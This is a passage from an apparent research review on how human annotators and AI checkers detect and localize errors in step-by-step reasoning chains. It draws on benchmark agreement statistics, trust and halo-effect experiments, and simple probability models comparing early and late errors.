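The puzzles in BIG-Bench Mistake produced much less disagreement. At least three people marked each chain, and Tyen and colleagues took the majority verdict. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.998 for keeping track of shuffled objects (5.4 steps on average), 0.996 for logical deduction (8.3 steps), 0.984 for arithmetic (5.0 steps) and 0.979 for sorting words (11.7 steps). Agreement was lowest on the longest chains and second lowest on the shortest, but the differences were tiny.

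The annotators of the word-sorting chains had no special training and read nearly 12 steps per chain on average, yet they almost never disagreed. Doctoral-level mathematicians initially disagreed on a third of the flawed solutions to school problems, and those solutions averaged about five steps. The number of steps cannot explain this difference. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous, and acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. In one word-sorting chain, step 4 puts the words in order but leaves out "hypochlorite", and step 5 restores it and gives the correct answer. A reader who checked only the answer would miss the omission, but anyone who noticed it would agree that it was a mistake.

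Tyen and colleagues contrasted this human agreement with the results of AI models, the best of which gave the right verdict on 53% of chains. That comparison is now out of date, since *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested newer reasoning models on the same puzzles and concluded that they had developed some ability to identify errors. The collection also has a fifth task, about matching brackets, which averages 24.5 steps and would have been the best test of length, but a program did most of the marking.

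DeltaBench, described in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), has much longer chains. Its 1,236 solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning average 4,418 tokens, with a maximum of 13,246. The researchers divided each chain into between 2 and 53 sections, with an average of 16. Annotators marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful and whether it began a new strategy. An average section is about 280 tokens, longer than any complete response in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues. Picking the right section therefore locates an error only to within a paragraph or more, which is less precise than naming a line.

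### Experts who mark every sentence

CELS is more informative about individual readers because at least two experts marked every sentence and, with few exceptions, worked independently. They also continued after finding an error. Recchia and colleagues labelled a sentence as flawed if both reviewers objected to it, or two out of three for law, and as ambiguous if only one did. Reviewers agreed on 84.1% of Lojban sentences, 80.3% of legal sentences and 79.9% of surgical sentences.

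These figures combine agreement that a sentence is sound with agreement that it is flawed, so they do not measure how often one reviewer noticed a flaw that another had noticed. The published counts allow a better estimate. In surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences and only one objected to another 479, so when one reviewer objected, the other did too about 71% of the time. For Lojban the figure is 88%. Some of the lone objections must have been false alarms and others errors that the second reviewer missed, but the counts do not show how many there were of each.

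Recchia and colleagues also had other experts judge some of the sentences on which the original reviewers had agreed. In law, one expert caught 81.6% of the flawed sentences and accepted 96.4% of the sound ones. In Lojban, one expert caught 86.7% and accepted 98.8%. In surgery, three experts voted, and the majority caught 89.7% and accepted 91.5%. The experts therefore missed between 10% and 18% of the flawed sentences, and these figures are the closest the collections come to human miss rates. They probably underestimate how often experts miss errors in general, because they cover only sentences on which the original reviewers had agreed (168 of 204 in the surgical sample).

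In the collection on computer programs, readers often disagreed about flaws in arguments that reached the right conclusion. Two programmers first judged whether each of about 650 short programs worked. They agreed 96.6% of the time, probably in part because they had to support their verdicts with test cases. They then read arguments an AI model had written about the same programs. Some arguments gave the right verdict for a wrong reason, such as saying that a program had a bug but describing the wrong one. In most of these cases, only one programmer identified a flaw, and the two gave matching accounts just 26.4% of the time, according to an AI model that compared their comments. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the task's ambiguity is partly to blame, but when they reviewed common failures, they also found that annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right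 verdict.

### Agreeing on the error but not the step

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues includes the most detailed comparison of whether people find an error and where they place it. Before the pilot mentioned earlier, in which six people each marked 18 solutions, the lead author marked nine other solutions as examples and recorded a training video. In the main study, physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Because nearly all of these were marked by only one physicist, the researchers compared the human labels with labels from AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 marked every solution, GPT-5.5 challenged its verdict and gave its own, and Claude then made a final decision.

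| Question | Pilot: agreement between pairs of people | Main study: agreement between people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

The last figure in the table, 51.4%, covers only solutions in which both the physicist and the AI models named a step. If one of them had picked a step at random, they would have agreed 15.1% of the time, so they agreed more often than chance but far from always. Corrected for guessing as described earlier, the agreement is about 43%. The figure also seems to come from few solutions. Yeadon and colleagues report 19 cases in which the physicist, the AI models and the final label all named the same step. If these are all the cases in which the physicist and the AI models agreed, the 51.4% comes from 37 solutions, with a margin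 of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

Low agreement between pairs makes individual readers look less accurate than they are, because two people agree only if both choose the same step. Suppose each annotator in the pilot had the same chance of choosing the right step, and wrong choices never coincided. An agreement rate of 43.4% would then mean each annotator was right about 66% of the time.

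The pilot rate rises to 64.3% if one step either way counts as agreement, but some of that increase is chance. In a ten-step chain, two people picking steps at random will name the same step 10% of the time and be within one step 28% of the time. If the pilot solutions were about that long, agreement corrected for guessing still rises from 37% to 50%, so people who disagreed often picked nearby steps. The AI monitors in the main study showed no such pattern, and when they did not have the answer, their corrected scores were about 20% by either standard.

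Discussions after the pilot showed that annotators had disagreed most over whether exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, finds that it fails and drops it, counted as an error. The team decided that trying and dropping an approach was acceptable but making a false claim along the way was not. Yeadon and colleagues also found that one could often defend either of two neighbouring steps as the first error.

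When readers have a low localization rate on hard material, they may have found the flaw but placed it one step away from the official label. If the label itself is uncertain, a careful reader might score only 60% or 70%, and the highest achievable score could fall as chains get longer, because they contain more steps that someone could reasonably blame. Lim and colleagues found that people localized 95.5% of errors in plain chains of about four steps, where there was less room to disagree about which step was wrong.

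Inserting errors deliberately helps establish where the first one is, but it may not remove all doubt. For one collection, Recchia and colleagues asked experts in biology, chemistry and physics to write or revise flawed solutions so that each had a clear first error. An AI model given the sound and flawed versions side by side identified the same first error as the expert in 73.8% of cases, compared with 92.6% for a collection based mainly on university mathematics. The researchers note that people can reasonably disagree about the first error in either collection, because it is not always clear whether a misleading but technically true statement counts as an error.

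### Where the first errors fall

In *ProcessBench*, a large share of first errors come early, in steps 1 to 4 of the GSM8K and MATH solutions and steps 2 to 6 of the olympiad ones. But flawed GSM8K solutions average only 5.3 steps, so an error placed at random would usually land in the first four anyway.

By a rough calculation from published totals, the first negative step in PRM800K came at around step 10 on average, much later than in *ProcessBench*. In the main phase of the project, labelers marked about ten steps per solution, stopping at the first negative step, and about 87% of the solutions did not end correctly. One likely reason for the difference is that a step in PRM800K is a single line, while the *ProcessBench* team used an AI model to regroup the text into logically complete paragraphs. Lightman and colleagues also selected wrong solutions that their AI checker had rated highly,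 and these may tend to go wrong later. An error at step 4 can therefore mean different things in the two collections.

The recorded position of an error also depends on what annotators noticed. Suppose a chain has separate errors at steps 2 and 7, and an annotator overlooks the first. The label will be step 7, so the data will show a detected late error instead of a missed early one. If annotators often miss early errors, the benchmark will appear to contain fewer of them than it does.

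Stopping at the first objection creates a bias in the other direction. With the false-alarm rate of 2% per step assumed earlier, an annotator will reach an error at step 2 about 98% of the time, but an error at step 12 only about 80% of the time, because a false alarm will sometimes end the marking first. Annotators would then label late errors correctly less often than early ones, even if both were equally easy to see. A majority vote reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Tyen and colleagues took account of a related problem by including some chains with correct answers, partly to provide examples of sound steps near the end.

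### Why the figures are not miss rates

A published label reflects the judgment of a group. If each of three annotators independently misses an error 20% of the time, a majority will miss it only about 10% of the time, so the label is more reliable than any one reader. But if all three miss an error for the same reason, such as a theorem that none of them knows well, the chain will be labeled sound and the data won't show the error. Agreement between annotators can be high in either case.

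Discarding disputed solutions removes many of the cases in which at least one person probably missed something. *ProcessBench* also discarded solutions that the annotators had judged sound despite a wrong final answer. These are the clearest misses, since a wrong answer must come from an error somewhere. They made up less than 1% of the solutions and were mostly for olympiad problems. That figure can't serve as a miss rate, because the annotators had the correct answer and could see that something was wrong before they found the faulty step.

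Access to the answer probably also affects where people look. Among the AI monitors Yeadon and colleagues tested, those given the correct answer missed fewer flawed solutions (16.5% instead of 38.3%) but more often blamed a step after the first error (34.7% instead of 20.9%). MPBench, another benchmark for AI checkers, reports results by error position. Both sets of results come from models and may not hold for people. Yeadon and colleagues warn that access to the answers may have made subtle errors easier to miss in their own labels when a solution's answer was right. They also found that 16 of 99 physics questions they examined closely had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer.

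Annotators also expect to find errors, because researchers deliberately show them flawed solutions. In BIG-Bench Mistake, 85% of the hand-marked chains had a wrong answer. One of the medical collections in *FindTheFlaws* suggests that this expectation can affect judgments. Clinicians judged an AI model's answers to 319 exam questions, and for the last 170, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model was right only 20% of the time. One clinician, who judged all the questions, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% after it. The other clinicians, who shared the questions between them, agreed with it about as often before the warning (53.7%) as after (54.1%). This is weak evidence because the questions before and after the warning were different, but a person who uses a mostly reliable chatbot is likely to be less suspicious than a PRM800K labeler.

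Finally, harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so a fall in agreement with length may only reflect difficulty.

### What individual labels could show

Much of this could be improved by analysing each annotator's verdict before the researchers combined them. For every chain, an analyst could form a label from all the annotators except one and check whether the remaining person gave the same verdict. With enough chains, a statistical model could then separate several influences:

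log-odds(annotator *i* names the agreed step) = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*<sub>*p*</sub> + *c* · log *n* + *d* · (*k*/*n*)

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the skill of the annotator, *b*<sub>*p*</sub> the ease of problem *p*, *n* the number of steps and *k* the position of the first error. A negative *c* would mean that people localize fewer errors in longer solutions to the same problem, and a negative *d* that they localize fewer near the end of a chain. The analysis would need problems with several solutions of different lengths, as well as the discarded chains, since long or confusing ones may be overrepresented among them. To study detection, researchers could fit the same model to whether the person reported any error.

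CELS would allow a simpler check of whether position matters. Its reviewers marked every sentence, so an analyst could see whether two reviewers become less likely to share an objection towards the end of an argument. If they do, and the total number of objections also falls, reduced attention would be a plausible explanation.

Neither analysis can reveal an error that everyone missed. Detecting those misses requires chains with known errors, and PRM800K contains some. To screen labelers and monitor their work, Lightman and colleagues used questions for which researchers had already marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. To join the main phase, labelers had to agree with these marks at least 75% of the time on 30 such questions. The researchers then added 10 to 20 more in each of ten rounds and gave them to labelers at random. They excluded the labels for these questions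 from model training, but the unfiltered release includes them. Sorting these labels by the position of the known error would measure fairly directly how often trained readers miss early and late mistakes. The results would apply only to readers who have seen the correct answer and have good reason to expect that the solution is wrong.

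## Trust built by sound early steps

Readers with no such warning may become less careful as they go. In trust carry-over, a reader who finds nothing wrong in the first five steps decides that the writer is reliable, checks step 6 less carefully and accepts a flaw there that they would have caught in step 1. Late errors should therefore be easier to miss than early ones. Tiredness or lack of time could produce the same pattern, but trust carry-over depends on the quality of the early steps. Five steps that the reader could not follow would be at least as tiring as five sound ones, but would give the reader less reason to trust the writer.

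### When it makes sense to relax

A reader who grows more trusting is not necessarily making a mistake. Imagine a reader who thinks that a writer is either careful, with a 1% chance of an error in each step, or careless, with a 20% chance, and considers the two equally likely. After *k* sound steps, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the writer is careless at

0.8<sup>*k*</sup> / (0.8<sup>*k*</sup> + 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>).

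| Sound steps so far | Probability that the writer is careless | Chance that the next step is wrong | Share of errors worth missing in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% | 35% |

The last column applies the earlier calculation for readers who set their own pace. If a step has a probability *r* of being wrong, the best reading time leaves a miss rate of *c*τ/(*rV*), so halving *r* doubles the miss rate. (The 10% in the top row is an arbitrary starting point.) After ten sound steps, a reader using the best reading time misses 35% of errors in the next step. But errors are rarer by then, so the reader still lets through about one error per hundred steps read, the same as at the start.

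A reader who trusts later steps because the early ones were sound will miss more late errors than early ones when an experimenter inserts errors equally often in both. The reader then looks careless, although the same habit would work well with ordinary writers whose early steps predict the quality of their later ones.

The calculation also assumes that the reader knows the earlier steps are sound, but in practice the reader knows only that nothing looked wrong. A reader who catches half of all errors should put the chance of an error in the eleventh step at 6.1%, twice the figure in the table. A reader who only glanced at the first ten steps has learned nothing about the writer and should stay at 10.5%. Trust carry-over becomes a mistake when readers count steps they barely checked as evidence that the writer is reliable. Their trust may keep growing even though this evidence gets weaker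 as they check less.

Early steps can also be a poor guide to later ones because they are easier. In the shop example, a writer who multiplies 12 by 6 correctly may not know that the tax is due on profit rather than income.

A reader who knows that the chain contains an error should grow more suspicious with each sound step. If exactly one of 12 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be wrong, the chance of an error is 8% at the first step and, after ten sound steps, 50% at the eleventh. Many of the people who labeled the step-annotated benchmarks knew that a solution had reached a wrong answer, so their labels are poor evidence of whether sound early steps make readers trust later ones.

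### Marking one student's answers in a row

Teachers have a similar problem when they mark exams, called the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences judgments of particular things the person does. In *Evaluating students*, Bertram (2012) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who early in his career marked all of one student's essays in succession and eventually noticed that the marks within each booklet were remarkably alike. The University of Zurich warns in its guidance that examiners who work this way tend to give too many points for later exercises if the student solved the first one well, and too few if the first went badly.

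Marking a student's exam booklet is probably the closest everyday parallel to reading a reasoning chain. Even an unbiased marker would give similar marks to the essays in a booklet, since a student who writes one good essay will probably write another. To isolate the halo effect, in which a good early essay raises the marks for later ones, researchers have to give the same essay to markers who have read different work beforehand.

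*Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014) reports an experiment with 159 academics and teaching assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to mark a good three-minute talk by a student, a poor talk by the same student, or no talk. Everyone then marked the same short email for writing quality. It contained misspellings such as "omportant". Markers who had seen the good talk gave the email 3.4 more points out of 100 than those who had seen the poor one. Those who had seen neither gave marks in between.

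The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36). If you picked one marker at random from each talk group, the one who had seen the good talk would give the higher mark about 60% of the time. The evidence for this modest effect is weak. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.04) only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction, and only after the researchers moved three extreme marks closer to the rest. With the original marks, *p* was 0.06, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.12. However, an earlier experiment by Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013) used the same talks with psychology markers and found a slightly larger gap of 4.2 points.

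The student also dressed better and wore make-up in the good talk, so the markers may have responded to her appearance as well as her performance. They also gave a score without listing errors, so the scores don't show whether a marker who enjoyed the talk missed misspellings, as trust carry-over would require, or noticed them all and forgave some.

In other experiments, a student's attractiveness, surname or reported giftedness affected marks, but some studies have found no such effect. Batten and colleagues (2013) gave academics written reports about students' reputations and found no significant bias in the academics' marking. Fogel and Nelson (1983) found no marking bias against primary school pupils identified as having learning disabilities. A good impression can probably raise later marks a little, but these experiments do not show that it makes markers overlook mistakes.

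### AI errors at the start or end of a series

Researchers who study trust in AI systems have run a more direct comparison, showing everyone the same right and wrong outputs in different orders. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly chosen by an AI system. Of these names, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had at least a year of university coursework in entomology.

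Among the people with this background, average trust was much higher when the correct names came first. That alone does not show a bias, because someone who only tracked the share of correct names so far would have reported an average of 80% over the eight ratings in the correct-first order and 17% in the other. Better evidence comes from the end of the experiment, when participants estimated the system's overall accuracy. Everyone had seen the same 40 photographs by then, so the order should not have mattered, but it still affected the experienced participants' estimates.

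However, experienced participants still noticed later errors after a good start. Of the 28 who saw the correct names first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. Those who saw the wrong names first were slower to change their minds, and only 8 of 27 said their trust had risen as the system improved. Novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell which names were wrong. Whether trust carries over from early steps may therefore depend on expertise, since readers who cannot judge those steps will gain as much confidence from flawed ones as from sound ones.

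The experienced group's trust dropped during a run of 21 wrong names. But someone reading a reasoning chain may have only one chance to notice that a reliable writer has made a mistake.

A later experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, measured participants' errors as well as their impressions. Participants used an AI video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. Some started with rules the tool handled well, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. The first group made significantly more errors over the task than the second because they relied too much on the tool's answers. The second group relied more on themselves but underestimated the tool. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a good start can make people accept wrong outputs. Its main limitation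 is that participants chose their own searches, so two people checking the same rules could see different outputs.

The same paper describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a model, while late errors reduced it only temporarily. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) also reports lasting effects of early errors, in a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI answer and the system's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. In the control group, the stated confidence was always a useful guide, and people soon began to bet more. Another group started the same way, but answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and were stated with high confidence. The system then went back to normal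 for the remaining 45 questions.

The five bad answers lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5. In a follow-up that varied the number of bad answers, people who saw five still bet only 5.3 cents after question 40, compared with 6.8 cents for those who saw none. A single bad answer had no statistically significant effect. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, though by less than on mathematics.

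After seeing the five bad answers, people trusted the system less and also judged it less accurately. They were right about it 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group. The researchers had invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers, which left people with no other guide once they stopped trusting the system's stated confidence. Someone who mistrusts a reasoning chain can check the next step more closely, but only if they know enough to check it.

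Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied people who did have such knowledge. Doctors diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each patient, they gave an initial diagnosis, saw one from a simulated AI system and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct diagnosis, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. When a doctor and the system disagreed and the system was wrong, the doctor switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. But when their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

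The 26% and 8% are close to what we would expect if trust carried over, because the doctors rated their trust before they saw the next diagnosis. But nobody assigned the doctors to high or low trust. Less skilled doctors may have trusted the system more and also had more reason to give up their own diagnoses. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to receive a run of good or bad advice, then show them all the same wrong diagnosis.

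Two other studies suggest that the details of a system's record matter less than one might expect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found that people used an AI system less after seeing more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had hypothesized that they would because they are more surprising. If this held within a reasoning chain, a slip in simple arithmetic would make readers no more suspicious than an error in a difficult inference. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), where participants debugged an AI system, the order of the tasks made no statistically significant difference to their performance.

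### Primacy, recency and an unbroken run

Psychologists call it primacy when early information influences people's beliefs too much, and recency when late information does. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, cites a 1992 paper by Hogarth and Einhorn on how these effects shape beliefs as people take in new evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence lead to the same belief in any order, so eight sound steps and two flawed ones should leave a reader with the same opinion of the writer whether the flaws come first or last. Order does matter if the reader instead keeps a trust score that moves by a fixed fraction after each step. Suppose the score starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after a sound step or towards 0 after a flawed one. It ends at 0.89 if the two flawed steps come first and at 0.59 if they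 come last, which is a recency effect. A reader whose score moved a long way at first and then hardly at all would show a primacy effect.

Readers prone to primacy and readers prone to recency both grow steadily more trusting during an unbroken run of sound steps. Every step before the first error is sound by definition, so primacy and recency lead to the same prediction about that error, provided the reader has not mistakenly objected to an earlier step. The predictions differ when a chain contains a harmless early misstep, such as an approach that the model tried and abandoned. Ten steps later, a reader prone to recency will have forgiven it, but one prone to primacy may still be suspicious.

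The experienced participants' trust in the insect study stayed low after a bad start, as primacy predicts, but fell after a good one, as recency predicts. Together with the slow recovery in the betting game, this suggests that people give more weight to errors than to correct answers. If so, a visible early mistake should increase scrutiny more than an equally long run of sound steps reduces it.

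Pesenti and colleagues also ran their own tests of order effects and found little sign of them. In the first of two experiments, 359 people looked at 40 heavily blurred photographs of faces. Each photograph had a box, supposedly drawn by an AI system, to show where the face was, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box was in the right place 60% of the time in every group, but its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

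Trust in the system should have led people to leave more of the misplaced boxes where they were. Pesenti and colleagues found that order had a statistically significant but small effect on how closely people agreed with the system, and a small and inconsistent effect on how accurately they placed the boxes. It had no effect on how accurate or trustworthy people thought the system was. In the second experiment, where people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the system in between, order had no effect on agreement. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had also found that order across sessions did not affect trust.

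The two experiments had 713 participants and directly measured whether people corrected wrong outputs, so they are good evidence against a large effect in quick visual tasks. They are less informative about reasoning chains, because even in the best half of a session one box in five was wrong, so nobody saw a long run of good outputs. Participants also had to act on every photograph, while someone reading a chain can move past a step without judging it.

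### From a series of tasks to a single chain

Nearly all of these experiments measure trust carried from one task to the next, and trust built within a single chain could work differently. In the betting game and the medical study, participants learned the right answer after every item. Someone reading a chain gets no such feedback after each step, so a missed error can increase trust as much as a sound step.

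The steps of a chain also depend on one another, unlike a series of insect identifications. Step 4 of a calculation often uses the result of step 3, so a reader who has verified step 3 has already done part of the work of checking step 4 and can reasonably spend less time on it. Researchers who recorded only reading times could mistake this faster reading for growing trust in the writer.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), each of 800 participants read only one reasoning chain, so there was no carry-over between tasks. Participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, then an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether something in it was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains sound and inserted an error into others. An omission removed a step the argument needed, a contradiction made the chain inconsistent with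 itself, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or the text. The figures here come from a later revision of the paper, which first appeared in November 2025.

Participants reported an error in 39.4% of chains with omissions, 69.0% of those with contradictions, 66.3% of those with hallucinations and 15.5% of those with no error. Omissions were the hardest to detect, perhaps because some readers thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

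After saying whether the reasoning contained an error, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments. People who reported an error tended to give lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. The experiment cannot show whether trusting readers check less carefully, because everyone answered the question about errors first, and finding an error could have lowered the trust rating. The researchers also did not manipulate trust, for instance by giving some readers a reason to think the model was reliable.

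Other results from Park and colleagues fit the idea that finding an error lowers trust. On flawed chains, the average trust rating was 1.99 among people who detected the error and 3.12 among those who missed it. On sound chains, it was 3.23. If people had missed errors because they were unusually trusting to begin with, they might have given higher ratings than readers of sound chains did, but their ratings were not higher. This comparison is only suggestive, because a flaw can make an argument less convincing even to readers who do not identify it.

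The verdict could also have influenced both answers. The researchers gave half of the chains a verdict that matched the scenario's label in its source collection, and gave the other half the opposite verdict. This changed how often people reported errors.

| Verdict | Sound chains | Omissions | Contradictions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
| Opposite of the label | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |

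When the verdict was the opposite of the label, people detected more errors of every kind but also raised far more false alarms. Averaged over the three types of error, balanced accuracy was about 71% whether or not the verdict matched the label. Readers who disliked the conclusion were more willing to say the reasoning was wrong, but by this measure were no better at telling flawed chains from sound ones. If the correlations pool both kinds of verdict, as they appear to, some of the link between low agreement and detection must come from this difference.

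Readers can also miss errors because they already agree with the conclusion. This is separate from the trust carried over from early steps, since it may make readers lenient from step 1.

### The effect of a confident tone

The researchers did vary the tone of the chains at random. Each chain was hedged, with words such as "might" and "possibly", neutral, or confident, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The effect was statistically significant, and because of the random assignment, readers' existing attitudes are unlikely to explain it.

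Park and colleagues describe these percentages as averages over the three types of error, but the percentages seem to include sound chains too. The three tone figures average 46%, while detection across the three types of error averages 58%. Including the false alarms on sound chains lowers that second average to 48%, which is much closer to the tone figures. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to object to any reasoning, including sound reasoning, without making them worse at finding flaws.

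The average trust rating was 2.70 for both the neutral and the confident tone, and agreement hardly changed. Readers can apparently become less critical without reporting more trust, so a study that measured only reported trust could miss a drop in scrutiny. Sound early steps might also make readers less watchful without changing their stated opinion of the model.

### What would count as a direct test

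None of the experiments described here changed the quality of a chain's early steps and then measured whether people caught the same later flaw. Existing data from Park and colleagues could give a first indication. Their procedure altered a selected sentence in each chain, so an analyst could check whether people detected fewer errors when a larger number of sound sentences came before the altered one. The published results do not break detection down this way. A decline in detection would be consistent with trust carry-over, but also with tiredness or differences between the sentences.

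A more conclusive test would compare readers who have different reasons to trust the same steps. Researchers could give everyone the same chain, with an error at step 10, and truthfully tell some readers that an expert had confirmed steps 1 to 9, while the rest judged those steps themselves. If trust carries over, the first group should miss the error more often, even if both groups spend the same time on the first nine steps. If both groups catch the error equally often but spend less time on step 10 than people who see that step near the start of a chain, tiredness would be a better explanation.

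## Early errors compared with late errors

Trust carry-over and tiredness would both make late errors easier to miss. Early errors may also be easier to notice because later steps use their results, and one of those steps may look odd. A late error has few or no steps after it, but it is close to the answer, which many readers check. Either kind of error could plausibly be easier to miss, depending on the sizes of these effects.

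### Inherited errors as clues

Let *p* be the chance that a reader catches the flawed step directly, *q* the chance of noticing trouble through any one step that depends on it, and *m* the number of dependent steps. To miss the error completely, the reader has to overlook the flawed step and then notice nothing in any of the dependent ones. If these chances are independent, the probability of detection is

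1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

In the shop example, *m* is 4 for the early error in Version A and 0 for the late error in Version B. With invented values of *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, readers would detect the error 74% of the time in Version A and 60% of the time in Version B. The extra 14 points come from readers who accept 12 × 6 = 74 but question a later figure, such as a tax of $32.50.

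The gap widens if readers become less vigilant as they read. If each sound earlier step multiplies *p* by 0.95, the five sound steps in Version B reduce its detection rate to 46%. Version A has no steps before its error, so *p* stays at 0.6. Readers who missed that error might also become less alert to the inherited ones, but if *q* shrinks by the same 5% per step, detection in Version A only falls to 72%.

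Suppose every reader rechecks the last line, with the same chance of success as on the first look. In Version B the error is in that line, so readers get a second chance to see that 120 − 30 is not 80. In Version A the subtraction in the last line, 130 − 32.50 = 97.50, is correct, so rechecking it only gives readers another chance to notice that the amounts are odd.

| Assumption | Version A detected | Version A, right step named | Version B detected, right step named |
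|---|---|---|---|
| Equal care throughout | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| Care falls with each sound step | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| Equal care, last line rechecked | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Care falls, last line rechecked | 76% | 60% | 71% |

The third column assumes that readers who first notice a problem in an inherited step blame that step. With equal care and no rechecking, the early error is easier to detect but no easier to localize. With rechecking, the late error is easier to localize, whether or not readers have become less careful. If readers instead traced every problem back to its source, localization in Version A would match detection.

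If readers take equal care, the late error becomes easier to detect once more than about 64% of them recheck the last line. The 84% is probably too high, since someone who misreads a subtraction once may well misread it again. Comparing the answer with a rough estimate would help less than redoing the subtraction, because $97.50 and $80 are both close enough to the correct answer of $90 to seem reasonable.

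The value of *q* is also uncertain. The four inherited errors may not give readers four independent chances to notice a problem, because a reader who sees nothing odd in a tax of $32.50 will probably accept a net of $97.50 too. If the four steps together gave only one chance, detection in Version A would be 64%. Some readers would also object to an untidy amount in a sound chain, so part of the apparent benefit of inherited errors could come from false alarms.

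Under the formula, lengthening a chain makes early errors easier to find and late errors harder to find. If each step uses the one before and *p* again falls by 5% per sound earlier step, detection of an error in step 1 rises from 76% in a six-step chain to 87% in a twelve-step one, because there are more inherited errors to notice. Detection of an error in the last step falls from 46% to 34%. These figures assume that readers spend as long on each step of the longer chain as on each step of the shorter one, and do not recheck the end. A study that mixed early and late errors could therefore find little effect of length, even though length affected the detection of both.

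### Noticing trouble in the wrong place

A step can also seem fine until the reader reaches the next one. Suppose a solution to the shop problem begins with "Boxes sold: 12" and continues with "Income for six days: 12 × 5 = 60". The number 12 is right for one day, so a reader has little reason to object until the second line gives an income that is far too low. The reader could then blame the first line for leaving out "per day" or the second for not multiplying by six.

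Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this problem formally in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. They distinguish whether a step is supported by the problem statement and earlier steps from whether it provides a valid basis for the next step. A checker that judges each step without looking ahead can test only the first property. They prove that this test is not always enough to find the earliest point at which the reasoning stops fitting together. The first step that such a checker rejects may be where an earlier error becomes visible, rather than where the writer introduced it.

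The paper develops its method for automatic checkers, so it doesn't estimate how often people mistake the step where they notice a problem for the step where the error occurred. If human annotators do this, it is another reason step-annotated benchmarks may place some first errors too late. The mistake should be more common for early errors because more later steps usually depend on them, and a reader might first notice something wrong at any of those steps.

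### Causal and logical dependence

To trace an odd result to its source, a reader has to know which earlier steps it depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a skill that sounds similar, but they measured a different kind of dependence from the kind that transmits an error. People did barely better than chance.

Each of the 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 multiple-choice questions about reasoning that two AI models had written for simple arithmetic problems. Each question showed the reasoning up to a highlighted target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. The researchers had determined the answers by removing earlier sentences one at a time, leaving everything else in place,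 and having the model write the target sentence again with random variation switched off. Participants also saw the beginning of the new sentence as a hint.

On average, participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was right only about 40% of the time.

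An illustration in the paper shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the marked sentences gives the length of the sprints, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began its next sentence differently. Removing the sentence about sprint length did not change the target, presumably because the model could still find the length in the problem.

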